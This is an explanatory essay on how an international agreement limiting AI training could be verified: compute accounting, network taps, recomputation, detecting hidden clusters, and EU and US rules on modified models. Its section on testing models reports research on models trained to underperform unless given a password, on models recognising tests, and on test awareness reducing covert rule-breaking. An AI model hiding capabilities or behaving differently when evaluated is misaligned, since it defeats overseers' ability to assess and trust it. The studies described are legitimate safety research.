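The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed some training into it, the program could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the problem. American inspectors faced the same risk when they recorded neutron readings from the SS-20 and SS-25. They dealt with it by taking the readings first and then choosing which canisters to open. Inspectors at a data centre would need an equivalent check, such as access to the code that runs during the recording.

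A sensor and a network limit would work well together. The sensor can detect training inside a single pod, which the network limit does not restrict, and the limit slows a large training run even if nobody responds to the sensor's alarm. Neither has to reveal the owner's weights or the customers' questions.

### When most of the training is inference

All these methods look for a weight update or for the traffic that follows one. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp both define training by the presence of a complete weight update. But in reinforcement learning, a chip that generates the model's attempts at a task is doing inference. A better sensor would not help with chips that only generate attempts, because it would correctly classify their work as inference.

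The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating text depends largely on the length of the attempts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two Cantonese reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. Generating text took 37 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 23 per cent for the larger in the first stage, and 81 and 87 per cent in the second, when the attempts were longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 per cent when they could run to 32,000 or more.

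Other measurements are lower. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and colleagues, 2026) found 49 and 58 per cent for a 32-billion-weight model on 16 chips. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 per cent across four training methods, using a small model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70 per cent for attempts of 16,000 tokens, and predicts that the share will grow as developers train models on longer, multi-step tasks. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), however, generating and judging answers took about 94 per cent of a 413-second step, and updating the weights took about ten seconds.

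These are mostly shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic can be much smaller. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with N parameters takes 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation is a quarter of the operations. It takes a larger share of the time because the chips spend much of it fetching weights from memory or waiting for the longest attempt to finish. If an agreement counted operations rather than chips and hours, generation would therefore make up a much smaller share of reinforcement learning.

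Reinforcement learning can also take up most of a project's computing. For the Cantonese models it used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the other stages of training combined. The developers started from existing models, so these figures exclude the original training, which probably took far more chip-hours. But anyone can start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their threshold of 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them.

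The network limit would still slow training somewhat, because the pods need new copies of the weights as the model improves. How much it slows training depends on the limit that negotiators choose. A full copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to arrive under Scher and Thiergart's limit, but less than two hours under Lucid Computing's. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that communication limits might hardly slow reinforcement learning unless inspectors could also account for nearly everything the chips did.

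Proponents of network limits concede much of this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the difference in traffic applies mainly to pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They leave reinforcement learning to future work. Lucid Computing treats its design as a first step and would later have inspectors rerun a sample of the work. The proponents' best argument is that a limit that stops only pretraining would still prevent anyone from building a much larger model to improve later, and that operators could install it soon.

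Scher and colleagues address the problem partly with a separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. The hall of ten thousand H100s could reach that cap in about seven hours at normal training speed, or somewhat longer if the chips spent most of their time generating text. The cap makes the rule clear, but a network limit would do little to enforce it.

Inference can also make a model more useful without changing its weights. A user can ask for many answers to the same problem and keep the best. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* uses 128 answers per problem. If a model solved a problem 5 per cent of the time and its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 128 would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or more than 99 per cent. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The right answer must also be recognised, which a machine can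 often do for computer code or a mathematical proof.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They were somewhat reassured because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to such research. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, and a network limit that lets a pod answer a hospital's questions would also let it do that research.

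## Accounting for what declared chips have computed

Network limits restrict what the equipment can do. The alternative is to leave the equipment unrestricted and have the owner declare every job its chips have run. The verifier then checks that the declaration is true and complete. In principle, this can separate a hospital's questions from banned research on the same chips, because the verifier can examine the work itself.

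Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work obeyed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The owner has no other large group of chips.

A cheater only needs to defeat the weakest of the four checks. The method, called compute accounting, tracks computation rather than electricity or software, because electricity has too many other uses and a copy of a program takes up almost no space.

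### Records the owner cannot rewrite

The accounting starts with an inventory, which determines how much the chips could have computed. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would register the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, much as every launcher counted as holding a missile under START.

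Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how the verifier could then collect records of the work. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, would sit where each group of chips connects to the outside. A tap would turn each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. Only hashes would leave the building. The owner would keep the data and a list matching each hash to its job.

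The owner is then committed to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, as the host was in New START's warhead inspections.

The verifier would choose hashes at random, and the owner would feed the original data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. At least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would check the data against the hash and rerun the job. The hardware doing the rerun would not receive the declared answer, so it could not copy it. A result would leave the sealed set only if all the computers produced it, and both sides would see everything that left.

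The design is elaborate because neither side can trust a complex chip that the other supplies. According to Cankaya, researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Soviet specialists could take apart an American neutron detector, but nobody can examine an AI chip that thoroughly. The design therefore requires both sides to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres.

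The taps themselves should be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping a data centre's links to the outside would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the centre cost, and tapping the much busier links inside about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Outside taps could be enough for inference, but a training run spreads over many groups of chips, so the verifier would need either taps on the inside links or a perimeter around the whole cluster.

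Recomputation might also help with reinforcement learning, which network limits handle badly. Attempts a model generates on one group of chips are useless for training until they reach the chips that update the weights. If the verifier can reproduce nearly everything that leaves the first group, the owner has little room to smuggle attempts out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests cutting that room to below 0.01 per cent. It estimates that governments would need about a year to introduce such measures, and that developers would need at least another year to work around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

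The owner could still send training attempts out openly, labelled as answers to customers. A rerun would confirm that the model had produced the text, but not what anyone used it for, so inspectors would need software that could recognise training attempts. Keeping the records would let inspectors search them again with better software, so a cheater would have to guess what future software might detect.

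### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of records are false, 300 random checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent are false, that probability falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

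The number of checks a verifier needs doesn't depend on how many records there are, so it could monitor a data centre that handles billions of requests a day by rerunning a few thousand of them. By comparison, New START's inspectors could check only about ten missiles a year.

The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record and that every record covers the same amount of computation. If records could differ in size, an owner could put an entire banned training run into one false record and hope that the verifier didn't pick it. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the owner to divide large jobs into small pieces, each with its own record.

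### When a rerun does not match

Rerunning a job on an AI chip doesn't always give exactly the same answer, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

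AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. Changing the order can change the total slightly. Even a tiny difference can lead the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

A mismatch could therefore mean that the owner lied, that a machine failed, or that an honest owner's chips added the numbers in a different order. Suppose one honest record in a thousand fails to match. In 3,000 checks, an honest owner would have about three mismatches, and an owner who had also falsified one record in a thousand would have about six. The verifier could not confidently tell the two owners apart. At Votkinsk, by contrast, inspectors could easily distinguish the two missiles by X-ray.

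Accepting near matches would reduce the false alarms, but an owner could hide data in the small differences. Cankaya thinks exact reruns are possible if the owner records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. Only that number of requests changes during normal inference. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns with a model of about 4 billion weights, using a program not yet optimized for speed.

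Even with exact arithmetic, hardware faults could cause mismatches, so the two sides would need to agree on how to handle them. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster and finally partial penalties. The owner would also want protection from a dishonest verifier, which could make its own computer fail on purpose and might leak one bit of secret information with each failure. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on how many failures either side will tolerate before investigating.

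Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, might eventually replace the sealed computers. They are slow to produce, and in one test a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Even at this speed, proving a sample of requests is useful. Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips producing proofs for a day could show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. Nobody has yet made the proofs reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding, so mismatches remain a problem for this method too.

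### What the draft agreement counts

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has one counting unit for hardware and another for work. The hardware unit is a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which a country must register and open to monitoring. The unit for work is the number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
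| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Owner reports it in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as approved medical or self-driving systems |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the hardware threshold. The threshold is still twice the limit that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described as clearly safe, according to a note on the website If Anyone Builds It.

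Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could scatter their hardware to avoid registration. The original draft already prohibited this, but someone caught with one small group of chips could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

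MIRI added a memory threshold for this reason in April 2026, in a proposal also posted on the forum LessWrong. The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Under a limit on computing power alone, an owner could have kept 106 of Nvidia's H20s at an unregistered site. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the new limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows only 13.

MIRI's estimate of the extra cost to evaders is uncertain because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to training runs larger than anyone has tried this way.

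### How much one per cent can hide

An H100 can do at most 989 × 10¹² operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, it might average 40 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Sixteen of them would then manage:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At this rate, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. Either way, breaking the ban with an unregistered cluster of this size would be slow.

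A large declared site is much more worrying. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the verifier accounted for 99 per cent of that, the unexplained 1 per cent would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twelve times the ban's threshold and enough to train nearly four models like DeepSeek-V3. To leave too little unexplained for even one banned run, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the work.

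Sampling can detect a banned run that the owner has disguised with false records. A run of 10²⁴ operations would be about 0.08 per cent of the site's work for the year, so the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record by rerunning a sample of about 3,700. But secret work for which the owner created no record would not show up in any sample.

To detect missing records, the verifier has to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, but that capacity is uncertain. Suppose the owner reports that its chips averaged 35 per cent of their maximum speed when they averaged 40. Over a year, the missing five percentage points come to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 150 times the ban's threshold. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation for a given job as an open problem. Until someone solves it, an owner could pass off secret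 work as inefficiency.

Power meters would help, because a chip uses less electricity when waiting for data than when calculating. Network taps would also help, because a secret job has to receive instructions and data and eventually send out its results.

The verifier could also check the chips' memory, since a secret model has to be stored somewhere. Cankaya describes filling all the free memory with random numbers and then asking for some of them back without warning. An owner who had overwritten some of the numbers with a hidden model would have to fetch them from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about a tenth of a microsecond. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the permanent storage would take hours. The check would interrupt honest work, so the verifier could do it only occasionally. Cankaya knew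 of no demonstration that a device on the network could use timing to tell one server's memory from another's.

The draft's ban is also stricter than available methods can enforce. Baker and colleagues designed their system to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the ban's threshold. The gap may grow as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year, so the same accounting error would hide a more capable model every year. Their agreement would restrict AI research partly to stop this decline.

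### Counting unexplained capacity as training

A rule modelled on START's warhead attribution would count unexplained computing capacity as training unless the owner showed otherwise. None of the proposals described here contains such a rule, so this is an inference from the nuclear treaties.

Some rules come close, but they apply to a whole site or to a party's conduct, and none of them converts unexplained capacity into a number of operations. The draft agreement, for example, requires chips that inspectors cannot verify to be switched off. It also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond its limits is trying to build superintelligence. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear agreements, inspectors could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation.

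An attribution rule would not work with a flat ban. At the site with 100,000 chips, an honest owner who could explain 99 per cent of the work would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations within about a month. The parties would instead need an annual allowance for unexplained computing, as START had a ceiling for attributed warheads. Large sites would find it almost impossible to stay within an allowance of 10²⁴ operations, while an allowance of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would give each of them enough for twelve banned runs.

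The rule would still have some value because an owner would gain nothing from keeping poor records. The owner knows what its chips did and could reduce its count by installing better meters or letting inspectors confirm that idle chips were off. But an owner whose chips would be counted as training anyway would have less reason not to train. Counting missiles at their maximum load had the same problem.

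A total is also less informative for computing than for warheads. The 1.2 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations could be a single banned run or 1,200 small runs of 10²² each, which would need no approval. The rule would have to treat them as a banned run, and many honest owners would object.

### Six layers of verification

Since no single method is reliable enough yet, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers". Each would use one kind of evidence to test all four claims about the owner's chips.

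| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their own work | The chips may be insecure or come from an untrusted supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, compared with declared and rerun work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff may be few and loyal |
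| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages, hacking | Third parties find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these layers could verify an agreement if the parties built it fully, and that using several together would compensate for failures in individual ones. However, the layers are not completely independent. The designs for network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in those computers could weaken both.

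Governments could start fairly quickly on the three layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could circumvent the other three until researchers make substantial progress.

By late 2026, researchers and companies had built or tested many of the parts:

- The German stock exchange in Frankfurt was already using 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its traffic, though not against a hostile state.
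- Researchers at Rice University had built a switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic.
- A company called Amodo had run early tests of wiping memory.
- Hausenloy and Li had built an AI inspector, based on Anthropic's Claude, that distinguished training from inference using readings such as power and temperature.
- The UK AI Security Institute had run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chips' built-in security to test a model confidentially.

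This list also includes the power sensors that researchers tested on single H200s in 2026. But the complete accounting system was still a working draft when Cankaya described it in mid-2026. The most advanced traffic-cleaning switch was reprogrammable, which makes it easier to tamper with, and nobody had built a version with fixed circuits. Engineers were still studying whether they could split the fastest optical links without disrupting them. Cankaya also did not know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which affects how much of it a verifier could explain.

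### Looking for hidden data centres

A complete account of declared chips would not reveal a banned run on undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues propose that each country find the clusters on its own territory, while the other parties check that it has not missed or hidden any. Their times in the table assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Useful ways for other countries to find it |
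|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Satellites, sales records |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

The registration dates closely follow the time a cluster of each size would need to break the ban, so the largest clusters come first. The order is sensible, but the dates leave almost no slack. The schedule is also slower than the one in the draft's main text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster.

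Large sites are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so ten thousand of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. An owner might disguise the power use by putting the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

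For smaller sites, investigators would compare sales records with the chips they could find, monitor smugglers and the repair trade, and interview technicians. The initial records would have large gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low estimate equals the number of chips at the large site in the earlier example.

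A state could also run prohibited work at a declared site that inspectors see less of. The draft allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centres, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, and uses more automated checks instead. Governments would probably insist on this, but it creates the same temptation as the CFE Treaty's exemption for ambulances.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that the ability to detect hidden capacity determines the smallest training run an agreement can control. They put the detection limit at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not actively conceal the site, and say concealment might raise that limit. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful and think sites with 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, though they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. If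 Koopmanschap and Barten are right, a cluster just too small to detect could break the draft's ban in a little over a day.

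## Model weights that serve permitted and banned uses

With compute accounting, a verifier could establish which model a group of chips ran. If an agreement permitted some models and banned others, the verifier would also need a way to tell whether a given model was permitted, and inspecting the weights would barely help. Two weight files can have the same size and format even if only one of the models can plan a cyberattack on a power grid, and nobody could tell which one by reading the numbers.

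The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but the Board considers their techniques inadequate for reliably proving those workings to another party.

Weights are also easy to copy. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive and would take an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection. A state that deleted a model in front of inspectors would therefore not prove that it had no other copies. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, each could watch the other's stock shrink.

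Even a correctly identified model can do both permitted and banned work. For example, a hospital and an attacker might both ask the same model to find security flaws in the hospital's software, and their requests may be identical. The two uses differ in who is asking and what they do with the answer.

### One test for every copy

A rule modeled on SALT II's type rule could make it unnecessary to inspect each file. If one version of a model showed a dangerous capability in a test, every copy of it and every model derived from it would count as having that capability.

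The rule works better for exact copies of model weights than it did for missiles, which always differ slightly from one another. A test result for one copy applies to all of them, provided they run with the same software and settings.

Derived models are much harder to classify. Owners often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may merge it with another, for instance by averaging the two sets of weights, or distil it by training a second model to imitate its answers. They can also connect it to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, which changes what it can do without changing its weights.

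A rule that classed every model derived from a dangerous model as dangerous would cover many harmless ones. If a strong general model failed the test, a version that a hospital had fine-tuned to summarise patients' notes would count as dangerous too. The hospital could ask for an exemption, but it would have to show that its version no longer had the dangerous capability and that nobody could easily restore it with more training.

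The same rule would miss some capable models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored above 70 per cent on a difficult American mathematics exam. DeepSeek had built it from an Alibaba model, so a verifier tracing its weights would find that model, not R1. A verifier with both models' weights could often recognise a fine-tuned model, because most of its weights stay close to its parent's, but distillation leaves no such resemblance to the model that produced the training examples.

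### When a changed model is a new model in European law

Regulators have already had to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

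Under the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If the total exceeds 10²⁵, the Act presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will.

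This presumption resembles the minimum warhead number that START set based on a missile's throw-weight. A company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as test scores, but it bears the burden of proof. It also cannot rely on safeguards it has added. That restriction makes sense because someone with the weights may be able to train the safeguards away, much as a workshop could reinstall the bench removed from an MT-LB.

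The term "high-impact" in the definition would also be a poor fit for a treaty. It means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. A model could therefore leave the category because others had improved, even though it was still just as dangerous.

The Commission uses a very broad rule for what counts as the same model when the company that trained it makes changes. The model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the company does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as work on the same model.

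A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other model. When a modification to a systemic-risk model meets the one-third test, the Commission presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities too.

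A third is a very high threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But a smaller change can still improve a model substantially. DeepSeek reported spending about 101,000 chip-hours on R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 that it trained further using only reinforcement learning. That was less than 4 per cent of the chip-hours in V3's main training phase, yet the model's score on the same mathematics exam rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70.

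Because DeepSeek did this itself, the guidelines would treat both versions as one model. If another company had done it to the published weights, the change would have fallen far short of the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the threshold is only indicative, but the company would have had little warning.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter, with a cap of 10²³ operations on "post-training". It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so an owner could not escape this lower cap by calling the result a new model. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, eleven times the cap.

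### Counting what went into a model

The Commission's guidelines also specify which computation counts toward the systemic-risk threshold.

| Change | What the new model inherits | Computation added to its total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nearly all the weights | The fine-tuning |
| Merging | A mixture of both models' weights | The training of both models |
| Distillation | Behaviour, but not necessarily weights | The new model's training, but not the parent's |
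| Adding tools | All the weights | None, if there is no further training |

Merging two separately trained models that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even if the merged model performed worse than either original. A model distilled from one far above the threshold could itself stay well under it.

The guidelines partly close that gap. If a developer trains on non-public text that a model generated, the computation used to generate it counts, including for any text the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten must count all 100. The computation doesn't count if the text is publicly accessible, because such text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This exemption would give a developer near the threshold a reason to publish the text it generates.

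The guidelines let companies estimate their totals, with an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company that reported 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. That tolerance is reasonable for a rule that imposes paperwork and safety duties, but rival states would probably dispute it if the rule imposed a ban.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, the date its AI Office began enforcement, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026 and gives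 the same 10²³ threshold, so other parts of the 2025 text may be out of date.

### Later training in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, though the National Law Review notes that some provisions start a year later.

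Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act.

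The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, counts the operations in the original training run together with those in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer trained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and later added 6 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the law would cover the model. A cumulative count prevents a developer from avoiding the law by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones.

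The Illinois bill also required developers to publish a report before or when they released a "substantially modified" version of a covered model. A large developer had to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This let the developer set its own criteria, much as START let bomber owners choose distinguishing features.

None of these counts includes added tools. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was broader. Under a draft on LegiPlex, a developer could certify a new model as safe only if it could exclude hazardous capabilities before training began, with a margin for later modifications. A California State Assembly committee analysis that uses the same terms defines such modifications to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. This approach fits how people use models better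 than a count of training operations does, but it would have required developers to predict what others might add. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### What a test can prove about a model

Training computation is only a proxy for capability, so a type rule would ideally depend on tests, as START's warhead count did. But developers test models privately, whereas each side in START could watch the other's missile flights. A model's test results also depend heavily on how the tester runs the test.

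A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model solves a task in 1 per cent of its attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no success, while a user who tries 500 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Better instructions, more time and better tools can also turn failures into successes.

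A state could also hide a capability on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. Inspectors might uncover a hidden capability the same way, but only if they are allowed to train the model as well as question it, and if they already have good examples of the dangerous work.

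Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even this version did not reach the level it classes as "high" risk. This test was more informative than questioning the model with its safeguards in place. However, OpenAI chose the training method, the tests and the threshold, and an outsider might have found a better training method.

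Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well do better.

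In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. In models including OpenAI's o3, awareness of being tested made covert rule-breaking less common. The experiments concerned misbehaviour rather than ability, so they do not show that models were deliberately failing capability tests. But a type rule based on tests would have to allow for that possibility, which START's negotiators did not have to consider for missiles.

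Results also vary between testers. The European Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first and said its AI Office might have to set a common approach. Two rival governments would need to agree on the questions, the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of fine-tuning, because each choice could change whether a model crosses the threshold.

The model's owner and the tester would also have to protect their secrets. The owner would not want to hand over the weights, and the tester would not want to reveal the questions, since the owner could then train the model to fail them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution called confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs the model on the questions using code that both sides have reviewed. Each side learns only the final result. Recent chips can do this, but the Board warns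 that some states could probably break the protection.

### Hashes and lists of approved models

Inspectors can establish which model file they tested much more reliably than they can establish what the model can do. The owner gives them a hash of the weights, the same kind of short fingerprint that compute accounting uses for records, before they choose their test questions. If the owner substitutes a weaker model for the test, its hash will not match. Recomputation could later confirm that the declared file produced a data centre's outputs.

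Hashes are nearly useless for listing banned models because a hash matches only exact copies of a file. Changing one of a model's billions of weights by the smallest possible amount produces a completely different hash but has no noticeable effect on the model's answers. An owner could also rearrange the weights so that the model calculates the same results in a different order. Either change would hide a banned model from inspectors who search for its original hash.

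A whitelist of allowed files avoids this problem because any altered file is banned until someone approves it. The trusted server proposed for network limits could enforce the list.

The burden then falls on honest owners. Companies routinely compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, and every compressed version has a new hash. The parties could approve a standard conversion along with the original file. A trusted computer could then repeat the conversion and confirm the result. Fine-tuned versions would need new tests, and a hospital might wait months for approval of a small improvement. If both governments had to agree, as all members did for new look-alikes under the CFE Treaty, either could delay the other's commercial models.

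The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow training runs above 10²² operations to use only whitelisted techniques. This restricts how new models are trained, but an inspector could not use the whitelist to determine whether a particular model file was permitted. A list of permitted files would not cover tools, since an approved model keeps the same hash when its owner connects it to new software. The parties would have to list the permitted software as well.

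### Models that stay on a company's servers

When a company hosts a model, it keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet. The company can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are, search its records for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also replace the model for everyone at once if a test reveals a problem. Unlike a hash or a capability test, these controls address how the model is used.

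They work best when the company wants to stop the misuse. A state that wanted to use its own company's model for banned research could order the company to exempt certain accounts and keep no records of them. A foreign inspector would then need independent evidence of what the chips had produced, and collecting it would conflict with the privacy of every honest customer.

The company's staff can use the model without going through the public service. The engrossed Illinois General Assembly bill addressed this by requiring large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give the agency some information about internal use, but they depend on the developer's own assessment.

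### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing the weights removes most of these controls. Anyone who downloads the file can run it without keeping records, train away its safeguards and pass on the result under another name. If a test later reveals a dangerous capability, the developer can take down the original but cannot recall the copies. A type rule would correctly classify every copy as dangerous, but nobody would know where the copies were.

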